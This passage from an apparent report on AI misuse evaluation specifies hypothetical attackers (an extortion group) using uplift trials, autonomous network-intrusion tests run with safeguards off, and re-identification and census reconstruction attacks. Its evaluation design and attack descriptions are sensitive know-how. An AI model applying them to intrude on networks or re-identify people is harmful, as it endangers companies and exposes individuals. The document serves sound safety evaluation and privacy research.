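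Microsoft's definition is ambiguous on this scale. Someone with a PhD might be at tier 3 or tier 4 for knowledge, depending on whether they have done the relevant practical work. Zhang draws on a study of weapons programmes that uses the term "sub-experts" for people with advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical weapons experience.

The tiers also help testers design a test. If the attacker is at tier 1 for AI skill, testers should try only prompts, while at tier 4 they should also retrain the model. For knowledge, Zhang suggests giving participants the solutions to the parts of the task that the real attacker could already do. Otherwise, participants may fail at a step that the attacker could do without a model.

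Zhang's own examples show that a tier number isn't enough by itself. He puts the radicalised graduate researcher at tier 2 for AI skill, although this person has hardly used anything beyond basic consumer interfaces, which is how he defines tier 1. The criminal group has "intermediate technical fluency", his label for tier 2, but he puts it at tier 3. An evaluator should write what the attacker can actually do next to each number, so that readers can spot such mismatches.

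### A skill floor and a skill ceiling

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, selected non-experts by their coursework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first three, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a major or minor in the field. For nuclear weapons, they needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, invited over 7,000 people, checked the qualifications of more than 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 participants.

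Some participants planned a hypothetical attack with web search only, and others had a model from the start. A third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Under the framework, uplift is material only if the model raises a score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model widely. In the chemical part, reviewers rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the model-assisted cases they assessed, but the plans showed no material uplift, so good instruction evidently didn't guarantee much better plans from these participants.

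The researchers set a skill floor because they reasoned that people without any technical education could not act on a model's guidance, and would face so many other obstacles that the additional risk is minimal. The nuclear part had no floor because its scenario was about stealing and smuggling material, which college courses don't teach.

These reasons are plausible for laboratory work but much weaker for cyberattacks, where a model can carry out the steps it recommends. The person who runs a finished re-identification agent doesn't need to understand how it works. An evaluator who applied the same skill floor to a cyber study might exclude the people whose abilities a model changes most.

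The framework also gives two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that skilled people can already plan such attacks, so including them would confuse their existing ability with the model's contribution and inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful for the comparison between groups. If chance or careful balancing puts equally skilled people in both groups, their existing ability raises both scores and largely cancels out. Experts might even make the effect look smaller, because their plans have less room to improve. The objection does apply to another of the framework's criteria, which compares the estimated chance that model-assisted plans would succeed with how often real plots have succeeded. That comparison has no control group, so skilled participants would raise the figure regardless of what the model contributed.

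The second reason is that most safety policies focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. Gupta and colleagues are right that this question calls for non-experts, but Anthropic's policy also refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Microsoft's also covers how much a model improves an expert's ability.

CSIS compares an attacker's existing expertise and resources to a ladder, to which a model adds rungs, and the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible to a gate at a certain height. The comparison suggests why a small gain for a capable attacker might matter more than a large gain for a novice, although CSIS doesn't make this claim. An attacker already near the gate may need only one more rung to reach it, while a beginner given five more may still be well short. CSIS cites a paper by Allison and Herzog, who argue that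 AI may lower the barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists and industrial capacity.

The disagreement depends on how many attempts each group makes and how much harm each success does, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 5%, and a capable group's from 40% to 50%. The uplift ratio is 5 for the novices and 1.25 for the capable group, but per hundred attempts the model adds four successes for the novices and ten for the capable group. If each success does equal harm, the model adds more harm through novices only if they make more than two and a half times as many attempts as the capable group. If the capable group does more harm per success, the novices would have to make even more attempts.

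Gupta and colleagues had good reason to exclude experts from their sample of non-experts, because an average over both groups would not describe either one. But a developer who tests only non-experts learns nothing about what experts can do. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. Each comparison needs its own participants and baseline.

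### Knowing the field, using the model and judging its answers

"Skill" covers at least three abilities in these studies. Zhang's tiers separate two of them, knowledge of the field and skill with AI. Gupta and colleagues also separated these two. They used coursework to decide who could take part, then tried to spread experience with language models evenly across the groups. Without that second step, one group might have done better because its members wrote better prompts.

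The third ability is telling a right answer from a wrong one. It often comes with knowledge of the field, but someone who has passed a chemistry course may still miss a confidently worded mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If one mistake ruins the attempt and errors are independent, a user who catches none of them succeeds about 35% of the time, and one who catches and corrects half succeeds about 60% of the time. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the figures are about 90% and 95%. The ability to check answers therefore matters less as models become more reliable, and a study that used an older model may overstate how much protection a novice's poor judgement provides.

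An agent can also do some of the checking. Thees and colleagues' agent gave 19 names, and 18 were right, largely because it gave no name when it lacked evidence. In two cases it rejected the right name for this reason. An agent that always gave its best guess would have identified more people, but it would also have given its user many more wrong names and no way to pick them out. The ICO's 2012 code makes a similar legal distinction, under which an educated guess doesn't count as identification even if it is correct.

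How much judgement an attacker needs also depends on the task. Someone who tries to log in to a computer finds out immediately whether it worked, even if they know little about computers, but someone who follows faulty advice on hiding money may not find out it was faulty until they are caught. Evaluators could measure this judgement directly by showing participants a mixture of correct and incorrect answers before the trial and recording how many they sort correctly.

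### The skills of the extortion group

To reach their goal, the extortionists must do more than break in, so the evaluator rates their knowledge of networks separately from their knowledge of extortion and hiding money.

| Field | Entry | What it means for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of breaking into networks | Tier 2: both know the main ideas and can follow instructions, but cannot plan an attack or rescue a failing one | Recruit people who have taken a course in computer security, or learned as much as a hobby, but have never worked in it |
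| Knowledge of extortion and hiding money | Tier 1: neither has done it before | Recruit nobody with experience of negotiation or financial crime |
| Skill with AI | Tier 3: one of them can connect a model to other software and set it to work on long tasks; neither can retrain it | Allow prompts, tools and workflows, but no further training |
| Judging answers | They can see whether a step on the network worked, but not whether advice on avoiding arrest is sound | Have experts score the advice that participants follow, including mistakes they would not notice |

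The first row sets a minimum skill level as well as a maximum, because this attacker has some knowledge. People with less knowledge may still be dangerous, so if the model can carry out most of a break-in by itself, the evaluator should repeat the test with people who have never studied computer security.

The AI entry is deliberately higher than the knowledge entries because people who want money have a reason to learn to use a tool that might earn it, and coding assistants make workflows easier to build. Participants with and without the new model should have similar experience with AI, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' study.

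All four entries are assumptions, and the first is probably the most important to vary. If one of the two used to work in computer security, the group would move from tier 2 to tier 4, and the model might save it time without teaching it much. The evaluator should test that version separately, with security professionals in both the model group and the control group.

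## Setting what the attacker knows and can obtain

However skilled they are, the two extortionists need information about a company, as well as money, time and access to a model. An intruder with a census file likewise needs facts from other sources, and statistical offices have had to work out which facts an intruder might have.

### How statistical offices chose key variables

Researchers at first chose key variables, the characteristics an intruder can match on, without much investigation. In 1990 Bethlehem and colleagues used age, sex, marital status and household composition, purely as an illustration. A year later Carter and colleagues used four variables plus geography because they thought these would distinguish people to a reasonably typical degree. Marsh and colleagues chose eight, including age, occupational group and housing tenure, because they assumed that large commercial databases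 in Britain might hold such details. Elliot and Dale reviewed these choices in the Statistics Netherlands volume, called them ad hoc, and blamed the habit of analysing the file instead of the intruder.

Elliot and Dale proposed judging each variable by its availability and quality. Availability depends on where an intruder could find the information. Some is in public lists such as the electoral register, some is in company and government databases, and some is what people know about their neighbours and colleagues.

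A variable's quality is how well it picks out one person. Age, occupation and place of residence do this well because they have many categories. A variable with few categories can also be useful if one answer is rare. Almost every British household had its own inside toilet, so this variable helps mainly to distinguish the few that did not. Errors and unpredictable changes reduce quality. For example, people often misreport the number of rooms in their home, and they may move house between surveys.

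| | High availability | Low availability |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | Prime keys | Critical keys |
| **Low quality** | Background keys | Inefficient keys |

An office should expect an intruder to use prime keys in every attempt. Background keys are easy to get but unreliable, and inefficient keys are hard to get and unreliable. Critical keys need the most thought, because an intruder who unexpectedly has one is much more dangerous.

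An intruder may also know that a particular person is in the file, which Elliot and Dale call response knowledge. It matters most for sample surveys because it removes their main protection, which is that most people are not in them. Suppose ten men in a city share the same age, job and family structure, and a survey file contains one record that fits them. There is a 10% chance that the record belongs to any given one of them. But if an intruder saw the interviewer call at one man's house, and the data contain no errors, the record must be his.

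Elliot and Dale advise assuming that an intruder can get any widely distributed file, which amounts to setting pr(opportunity) ≈ 1. An evaluator should likewise assume that an AI attacker has, besides the new model, any tool that anyone can get, such as a search engine or last year's public models.

### Surveys of what outside databases hold

Elliot and Dale's table still relied on someone's judgement about what was available. By 2011, researchers at the University of Manchester, funded by the UK's Office for National Statistics, were replacing that judgement with surveys. In *Formalizing the Selection of Key Variables in Disclosure Risk Scenarios*, Elliot, Mackey and Purdam called the earlier practice "informed guesswork" and their own approach data environment analysis.

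The researchers mostly collected blank forms. If a bank's application form asks for an applicant's employment status in six categories, the bank probably stores the answer in those six categories. The researchers could infer what a private database contained without seeing it. They recorded the questions from each form in a catalogue, and a program compared the catalogue with the file an office wanted to release. For each variable, the program found the most detailed set of categories that both could support. A user could also limit the comparison to common variables, such as those that at least half of all banks collected.

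Besides using forms, researchers filled in online orders for invented customers, stopping when the site asked for payment, and consulted companies that sell consumer data. They proposed giving an independent researcher a fixed time to find as much public information as possible about particular variables.

Elliot and colleagues also scored how hard it was to obtain each public source. They gave each source 1 to 4 points for how it is accessed, 1 to 3 for whether one can see the whole database or only single entries, and 1 to 3 for price. They rated a total of 3 or 4 as low, 5 to 7 as low to medium, and 8 or more as medium to high. An office would then add a source's variables to the list for any intruder with enough resources to obtain it.

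The score was a first attempt, which its creators called very rudimentary. Adding up the points can give the same total to a source that takes money to use and one that takes effort. An expensive database that anyone can download in full from a website or an information centre gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. A free register that is available only online and returns several similar names per search gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A patient intruder with no money can use only the register. Money and effort therefore need separate entries for both intruders and AI attackers.

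### Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix

Three cases show what happens when an organisation misjudges what outsiders know. In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts agency that insures state employees gave researchers a file of hospital visits with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, set out to find Governor William Weld's record. She knew that he lived in Cambridge, and she bought the city's electoral roll for $20. Both the roll and the hospital file gave date of birth, sex and postcode. Six people on the roll had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode area. Sweeney also had response knowledge, meaning she knew Weld was in the file, because a governor is a state employee.

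Sweeney identified one person, Weld, and Daniel Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that even this match was less certain than it seemed. Many Cambridge residents were not on the electoral roll, so the hospital record could have belonged to an unregistered man with the same details. The match was also unusually easy to confirm, because newspapers had reported that Weld collapsed at a public ceremony and went to hospital. The criticism is fair, but date of birth, sex and postcode together can still identify many people. Sweeney later estimated that they single out 87% of Americans, and a later estimate by Philippe Golle was 63%.

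In August 2006, the internet company AOL released the search histories of about 650,000 users for research, after replacing each user's name with a number. In *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013) recount how The New York Times identified user 4417749 by comparing her searches with other information. She had searched for people with her own surname and for landscapers in her small town in Georgia. When reporters contacted her, she confirmed that the searches were hers.

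Most of the later criticism was directed at AOL, which apologised and withdrew the file after others had copied it. The case is poor evidence about disclosure control because AOL had used hardly any. It left the text of every search unchanged, although people often search for their own names and streets.

Netflix had taken more care with its film ratings. It deleted or altered some subscribers' ratings and dates and added false ones, as Tudor and colleagues describe. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched the ratings with public reviews that a few dozen people had posted on the Internet Movie Database, and identified two subscribers. Their method worked even when some ratings and dates were wrong, so Netflix's changes gave little protection.

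The researchers found only two matches and could not check either against Netflix's own records. They relied instead on how far the best match stood out from the second best, which was about 28 standard deviations for one subscriber and 15 for the other. Gaps that large are unlikely to arise by chance. However, the attack works only on people who rate films in public. Subscribers sued Netflix in 2009, and it cancelled a planned second contest the following year.

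All three organisations looked at their own files to decide which details identify people. They removed obvious identifiers, such as names and account details, and kept the information that researchers wanted. But whether a column identifies someone depends on who else has the same information. Nobody could learn from the Netflix file that some subscribers had published the same opinions elsewhere, or from the hospital file that the city sold a list with three matching columns.

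The cases also show a weakness in Elliot and Dale's table, which gives each variable one level of availability even though availability varies from person to person. An intruder rarely knows when a stranger was in hospital, but anyone who read the newspapers knew when Weld was. Most people's film ratings are private, but some people post theirs publicly. An office that rates availability for the average person will underestimate the risk to people whose information is easiest to find.

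Elliot and colleagues did not fully accept this lesson. They suggested that statistical offices had a good case for ignoring what people publish about themselves online, partly because people publish it voluntarily. This may be a reasonable view of who is to blame, but it is a poor way to specify an intruder, since the Netflix attack used this kind of information.

### What the control group should have

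An AI evaluator makes a similar mistake by judging a model's danger from its answers without a control group. The control group's resources correspond to an intruder's auxiliary information. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving this group search engines, documentation and whatever else people would normally use. A control group with too few resources would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

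The choice of resources can change the result more than the model does. In the invented example below, both groups have the resources in the first column, and one group also has the new model.

| What both groups have | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and a search engine | 5% | 30% | 6 | 25 points |
| The same, plus older public models | 15% | 30% | 2 | 15 points |
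| The same, plus an experienced colleague | 24% | 36% | 1.5 | 12 points |

All three rows describe the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. A developer who used that threshold would report a concern when comparing the model against the first control group, but not against the other two.

To measure what a new release changes, evaluators should include older models in the comparison, because the attacker can already use them. But developers who always compare a new model with the previous one can miss a large change that happens in small steps. If three successive models raise an attacker's success rate from 5% to 10%, then to 20%, then to 40%, each release has an uplift ratio of 2, but the three together have a ratio of 8. Evaluators should run two control groups, one with the best tools available before the release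 and one with no AI at all, which gives successive releases a fixed point of comparison.

A trial from March 2026 shows how much the interpretation depends on this choice. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several frontier models and a similar group only internet search, then tested both on biosecurity knowledge. According to Zhang, the group with models was about four times as accurate. This is an estimate of the effect of having such models at all, not of what one more model would add for someone who already uses the others.

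Elliot and Dale's table can help an evaluator decide what else to include. Search engines, textbooks and older models are useful and easy to get, so every control group that represents an attacker with AI should have them. An experienced colleague resembles a critical key, because one would help a lot but few attackers know one who would assist with a crime. If the evaluator gives every control group an expert adviser, the trial will hide one of the main things a model might provide, which is expert advice without the risk of being reported to the police. It would be better to test an attacker who has an adviser as a separate case.

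Evaluators could also borrow the Manchester researchers' timed search. Before the trial, they could give an independent person the attacker's budget and a week to collect, without using the new model, every tool and source that might help. Whatever that person finds should go to the control group. This would cost little compared with the trial, and it would replace a guess about the attacker's resources with a list that others can check.

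### Money, time and equipment

Zhang's taxonomy keeps money, time and equipment separate, which avoids the problem with the Manchester score.

| Tier | Money | Time, including preparation | Equipment and facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under a day | Anything the public can get |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week | Restricted resources that someone else controls |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month | Purpose-built resources of the attacker's own |
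| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months | Large, permanent facilities |
| 5 | Over $10 million | Over six months | (no fifth tier) |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, cost about $69 million. These figures help rule out implausible budgets, but they don't show how much attackers could have spent, because a plot that cost $5,000 may have needed no more.

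The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases with known dates. Planning took ten days or less in about a fifth of them. For cyberattacks, he used figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. That period excludes all preparation, and detection may come long before or after the attacker has finished. Zhang accepts that the two sources measure different phases and treats them as rough guides. An evaluator who used 14 days as a criminal's whole time horizon would probably set it too low.

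Money and equipment are easy to confuse when the attacker rents the equipment. The second and third equipment tiers differ in who controls the equipment, since a university or a hosting company can withdraw access to what it owns. Zhang reserves tier 3 for attackers who own their infrastructure, but he puts his example of a criminal group there even though it rents. A specification should record who controls the servers, because an owner who can switch them off constrains the attacker.

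Time in the test also isn't equivalent to time in the specification, because participants spend their first hours learning an unfamiliar environment. A real attacker with familiar tools would not have to do this. Zhang warns that a short session can therefore make the attacker look weaker. Evaluators can let participants practise on a harmless task first and start timing afterwards.

### Model access and the number of attempts

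Two further fields apply only to AI. Neither is among Zhang's six attributes, although both depend on the attacker's money and technical skill.

Model access means how the attacker gets the model. A customer of a hosted model has to get past its safeguards, and the developer can close the account. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards in private. Others may have special permission to use a less restricted version, or may reach a model through a company that uses it, as the thieves did at Binance. An evaluator has to decide which of these attackers the test represents before switching the safeguards on or off.

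The elicitation budget is how much the attacker can spend on elicitation, including computing and repeated attempts. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found models succeeded more often on cyber tasks when they could generate more text while working, so earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do.

Several developers promise to match this budget to real attackers. Microsoft's policy refers to the resources "available to actors", and OpenAI aims for the high end of the effort it expects from attackers. Neither gives an amount. Zhang asks whether success within five tries or within a hundred would better represent the attacker the developers have in mind.

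The difference is large. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and an 87% chance in a hundred. A developer could honestly report either figure, but they describe different attackers. The second attacker has twenty times as much compute, can wait for a hundred attempts to finish and can tell which one worked.

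The attacker must also be able to fail without consequences. Evaluators usually restore the simulated network after each run, but a real company may notice an attempt and improve its defences. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would get in before being shut out about 83% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, the attacker would get in only about 17% of the time, even with unlimited money and patience.

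This constraint is weaker for attackers like the extortionists, who can move on to another company whose defenders don't know about the earlier attempts. A hundred tries could therefore represent a criminal who tries a hundred companies, but a spy who needs one particular ministry may not get even five. Repeated attempts on the same network may also all fail for the same reason, in which case the formula overstates how much trying again helps.

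### Reading the attacker from a test

Most published evaluations do not state the attacker's resources. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for comparing the dangerous capabilities of different models, is an exception. Its stated attacker has general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge, can hold repeated conversations with a commercial model and has no laboratory. However, the attacker it tests is stronger, because the test uses questions that experts selected and an automated system that gradually increases the pressure on the model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore apply to a non-expert who has such tools.

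When evaluators do not describe the attacker, readers can infer one from the test conditions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a December 2026 result on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12.

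If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%, so the attacker needs few attempts. The other conditions also describe the attacker.

| Field | Condition in the test | Attacker it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 | Tier 1 for computing |
| Time | Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes | Probably tier 1, once everything is set up |
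| Model access | Cyber safeguards switched off | Someone who has removed or bypassed them, or has special permission |
| Starting position | A setup error gave extra access | Someone with more access to the network than the institute intended |
| Opposition | No active defenders | Someone attacking a company that nobody is watching |

Almost anyone could afford the $168, but few people could get a frontier model without safeguards. The $168 pays only for computing and doesn't include whatever it would take to get such a model. The implied attacker therefore has little money but does have this access, which is rare while the safeguards hold. If someone found a reliable way around the safeguards, or a similar model's weights became public, such attackers would become common and $168 would be a realistic estimate of the cost.

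Some of the conditions made the test harder. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in. In many cyber tests the designers do plant one. A participant who knows this has something like response knowledge, because they know that a solution exists and that it is worth continuing to search. The Astra models had no guarantee that a solution existed. Real companies may also have weaker defences than Zero Energy, and a real attacker could help the model when it got stuck.

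Thesis9 correctly concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company, and the institute makes a similar point about the safeguards. But Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is compatible with Thesis9's conclusion, because a company planning its defences has to consider not only the model's ordinary customers today but also attackers who may soon have similar abilities without the safeguards.

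The missing defenders and the setup error are harder to interpret, because both made the attack easier by an unknown amount. The institute could measure that amount by repeating the runs with the error corrected, and then again with people monitoring the network. Until someone does, an evaluator applying the result to a different attacker should treat it as evidence that the break-in is possible, not as an estimate of how often it would succeed.

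### The resources of the extortion group

The evaluator now gives the two extortionists a budget and a starting point.

| Field | Entry | What it means for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the victim | Only what is public, such as its website and its employees' online profiles | Give each simulated company a realistic public presence |
| Knowledge that an attack can work | None | Do not tell participants whether a network has a way in |
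| Access at the start | None: no passwords and nobody inside | Check that the setup gives them no head start |
| Money | Tier 2: $5,000 in total | Record all spending, including the price of any service that participants simulate buying |
| Time | Tier 3: a month of evenings and weekends, about 100 hours each | Spread the sessions over several weeks, after a practice task |
| Equipment | Tier 1: two laptops and rented servers | Provide nothing that the public cannot buy |
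| Model access | An ordinary paid account, with safeguards on | Test the version that customers will get |
| Elicitation budget | $2,000 of the $5,000, for up to ten full attempts | Let them divide the attempts among several companies |
| Resources without the new model | Search, textbooks, free security software and older public models | Give all of these to both groups, and add a third group with no AI |

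The limit of ten attempts follows from the budget. At the median cost of a Zero Energy run, $2,000 would pay for eleven attempts, and the two would probably waste some of it learning to use the model. If the price of computing halves, the same group can afford about twice as many attempts, so the evaluator should record the budget in dollars and recalculate the limit for each new model.

Two of the entries could easily be wrong. Criminals can buy stolen passwords, so the evaluator should add a version in which the group spends $1,000 on a working login for one company. The group might also find a way around the safeguards, or somebody else might publish one, so the evaluator should repeat the trial with the safeguards off and report the two results separately. The result with safeguards on estimates what the group could do when the model is released, and the result with them off estimates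 what it could do if they failed.

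## Checking for attack methods that were assumed away

The entries so far describe the two extortionists' aims, skills and resources. An attacker specification also depends on assumptions about which attack methods can work. Evaluators seldom write these assumptions down because they seem like facts. In 2010, the US Census Bureau made such an assumption about what an intruder could do with published tables.

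### Separate rules for tables and microdata

The 2010 census recorded 308,745,538 people. Before publishing anything, the Census Bureau swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, so that an intruder could not be certain a record belonged where it appeared. The Bureau considered swapping insufficient for microdata, so it released only a 10% sample, altered some of the values, and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

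The Bureau added no further protection to its tables because it assumed that combining people into totals already hid them. It published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. Some of the 6.2 million inhabited blocks had one resident.

Other statistical offices also had separate rules for tables and microdata. They knew that an intruder could subtract one table from another, as in the example of the five-year-olds. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, note that agencies had developed defences against such disclosures over decades. But those defences mostly dealt with a few tables at a time. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that publishing enough accurate statistics about a database eventually lets others rebuild it. The Bureau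 still treated this risk as hypothetical in 2010, but the National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) describes it as no longer hypothetical.

### Rebuilding records from published counts

Reconstruction means working backwards from published tables to a list of individual records that would produce them. Suppose the tables for a block show three residents: a man in his thirties, a woman in her thirties and a woman in her seventies. The tables also show that one resident is White and two are Black, and that one of the three is Hispanic. Any of the three could be the White resident and any could be the Hispanic one, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible lists, and each further table rules some of them out.

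| What the next table shows | Lists still possible |
|---|---|
| (the counts above) | 9 |
| The White resident is a woman in her seventies | 3 |
| The Hispanic resident is Black | 2 |
| The Hispanic resident is a man in his thirties | 1 |

The remaining list describes a Black Hispanic man in his thirties, a Black non-Hispanic woman in her thirties and a White non-Hispanic woman in her seventies, each in more detail than any single table gives.

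The same reasoning works on real blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023; final version 2025), Abowd, Adams and colleagues describe a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that this person is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. They also reconstruct a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, where only one list of residents fits the tables. The list contains only one White man, aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knows the name, address, sex and age of the man in that age group can learn the race and ethnicity in his census record.

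Larger blocks need a computer. Let x_r be the number of residents of type r, where a type is a combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every published count c is then a sum of some of these unknowns:

c = Σ x_r, over all types r that the count includes

The unknowns must be non-negative whole numbers. Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Bureau, wrote these equations for 34 of the 2010 tables and used commercial optimisation software to find a solution for every block in the country. Each solution gave a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each person.

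A solution may still be wrong, because several lists can satisfy the same equations. The researchers calculated the largest share of records in which any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that share was zero, so the reconstruction had to be exact. An intruder can do this calculation with published data alone, and so can tell which blocks' reconstructions must be exact. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

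The figure of 97 million has two limits. Ages are exact only up to 21; above that, the records mostly give ranges of a few years, such as 25 to 29. The reconstruction also reproduces the file as it stood after swapping, including any records that had been moved. Of all reconstructed records, 91.9% matched people's actual census records on all five variables with grouped ages, and 46.6% did with exact ages.

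The number of exact reconstructions would probably rise if an intruder used more tables. An earlier version of the study used 32 tables and exactly reconstructed the records of 82.9 million people. Adding two tables on race increased that number by 14.3 million. The 34 tables contain about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics.

### Linking the records to names

Reconstructed records have no names, and Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, accept that reconstruction alone is not disclosure. To learn something about a known person, an intruder needs an outside file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The intruder converts each address to a census block, finds a reconstructed record there with the same sex and age, and copies that record's race and ethnicity into the outside file.

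Abowd and colleagues simulated this step with two different outside files. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial firms between 2009 and 2011. Only 37% of its records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. For the other file, the researchers took these details from the confidential census itself, which made it nearly perfect. A company or government with good records of its own would have a file somewhere between the two in quality. Abowd and Hawes say that better commercial data than the Bureau's were available in 2010.

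The researchers then checked the results against the confidential census. They also tried two ways of guessing without reconstruction. In the first, they assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block. In the second, they guessed at random in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic makeup, so they guessed White 80% of the time in a block that was 80% White.

| | Commercial data | Near-perfect data |
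|---|---|---|
| People in the intruder's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Linked to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million (57.9%) | 267.8 million (97.0%) |
| Linked correctly | 68.5 million (23.9%) | 208.5 million (75.5%) |
| **Share of links that are correct, everyone** | | |
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Guessing the most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| **Share of links that are correct, most exposed people** | | |
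| Reconstruction | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the most common answer | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The most exposed people live in blocks that were reconstructed exactly, are each the only person of their sex and age group there, and differ from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity. The White man in the Alabama block is an example. Reconstruction does about as well as guessing for the population as a whole, but it is far more accurate for these people.

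The 95% figures leave some people out. Of the 3.4 million most exposed people in the near-perfect file, the simulated intruder linked 2.4 million, 2.3 million of them correctly. The other million had no matching record, presumably because swapping had moved theirs, so swapping did protect some people. With the commercial data, the 95.4% covers only people whom the file placed in the correct block. A real intruder would also have had many out-of-date addresses and no easy way to recognise them, so it would have been right less often.

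### Chance, exact ages and ordinary inference

The Bureau released its first results in 2019 and more detail in 2021, during a lawsuit over its plans for the 2020 census. It had chosen to replace its old protections with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random error to published counts. Many researchers who depend on accurate counts objected, and several disputed the experiment the Bureau used to justify the change.

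Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many of the reported matches were due to chance. The Bureau had found that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched someone in the block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, drew new age-sex combinations at random, and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone in a block its most common race and ethnicity is correct for 77.8% of people, so they expected about 0.526 × 0.778 = 41% of records to match by chance.

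Abowd and colleagues replied that this method overstates how many matches occur by chance. If a block has one woman aged 30, ten random draws of "woman, 30" all count as matches with her, while she can match only once under the Bureau's procedure. They also added the two guessing strategies to their study.

The critics were right about the national totals. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer was correct more often than reconstruction, so the 68.5 million correct links are not 68.5 million breaches of confidentiality. But luck cannot explain the results for the most exposed people, because guessing the most common answer almost always fails for them. Ruggles and Van Riper's figures already suggested this. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, their random guesses matched on age and sex 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's records matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity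 just over 20% of the time.

Ruggles and Van Riper made another argument about chance, based on an experiment in which the Bureau swapped half of all households. The overall match rate barely fell, from 44.6% to 42.7%, so they concluded that most of the matches must have been accidental. The final study makes it possible to check this argument. Among the most exposed people, the share of correct links fell from more than 97% when the researchers swapped 5% of households to about 77% when they swapped half. Accidental links would have survived the swapping, so real information must have produced many of the correct ones.

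Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions. His example is 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 in one part of Laramie County, Wyoming. The tables for the wider area show that one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29, but the tables for each block give only the age group. The number of ways to assign the ages is:

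13 × 792 × 10 × 3 × 1 = 308,880

Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in the age group and linked each to an invented outside file. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16% of the records, and no record received the same name in all ten.

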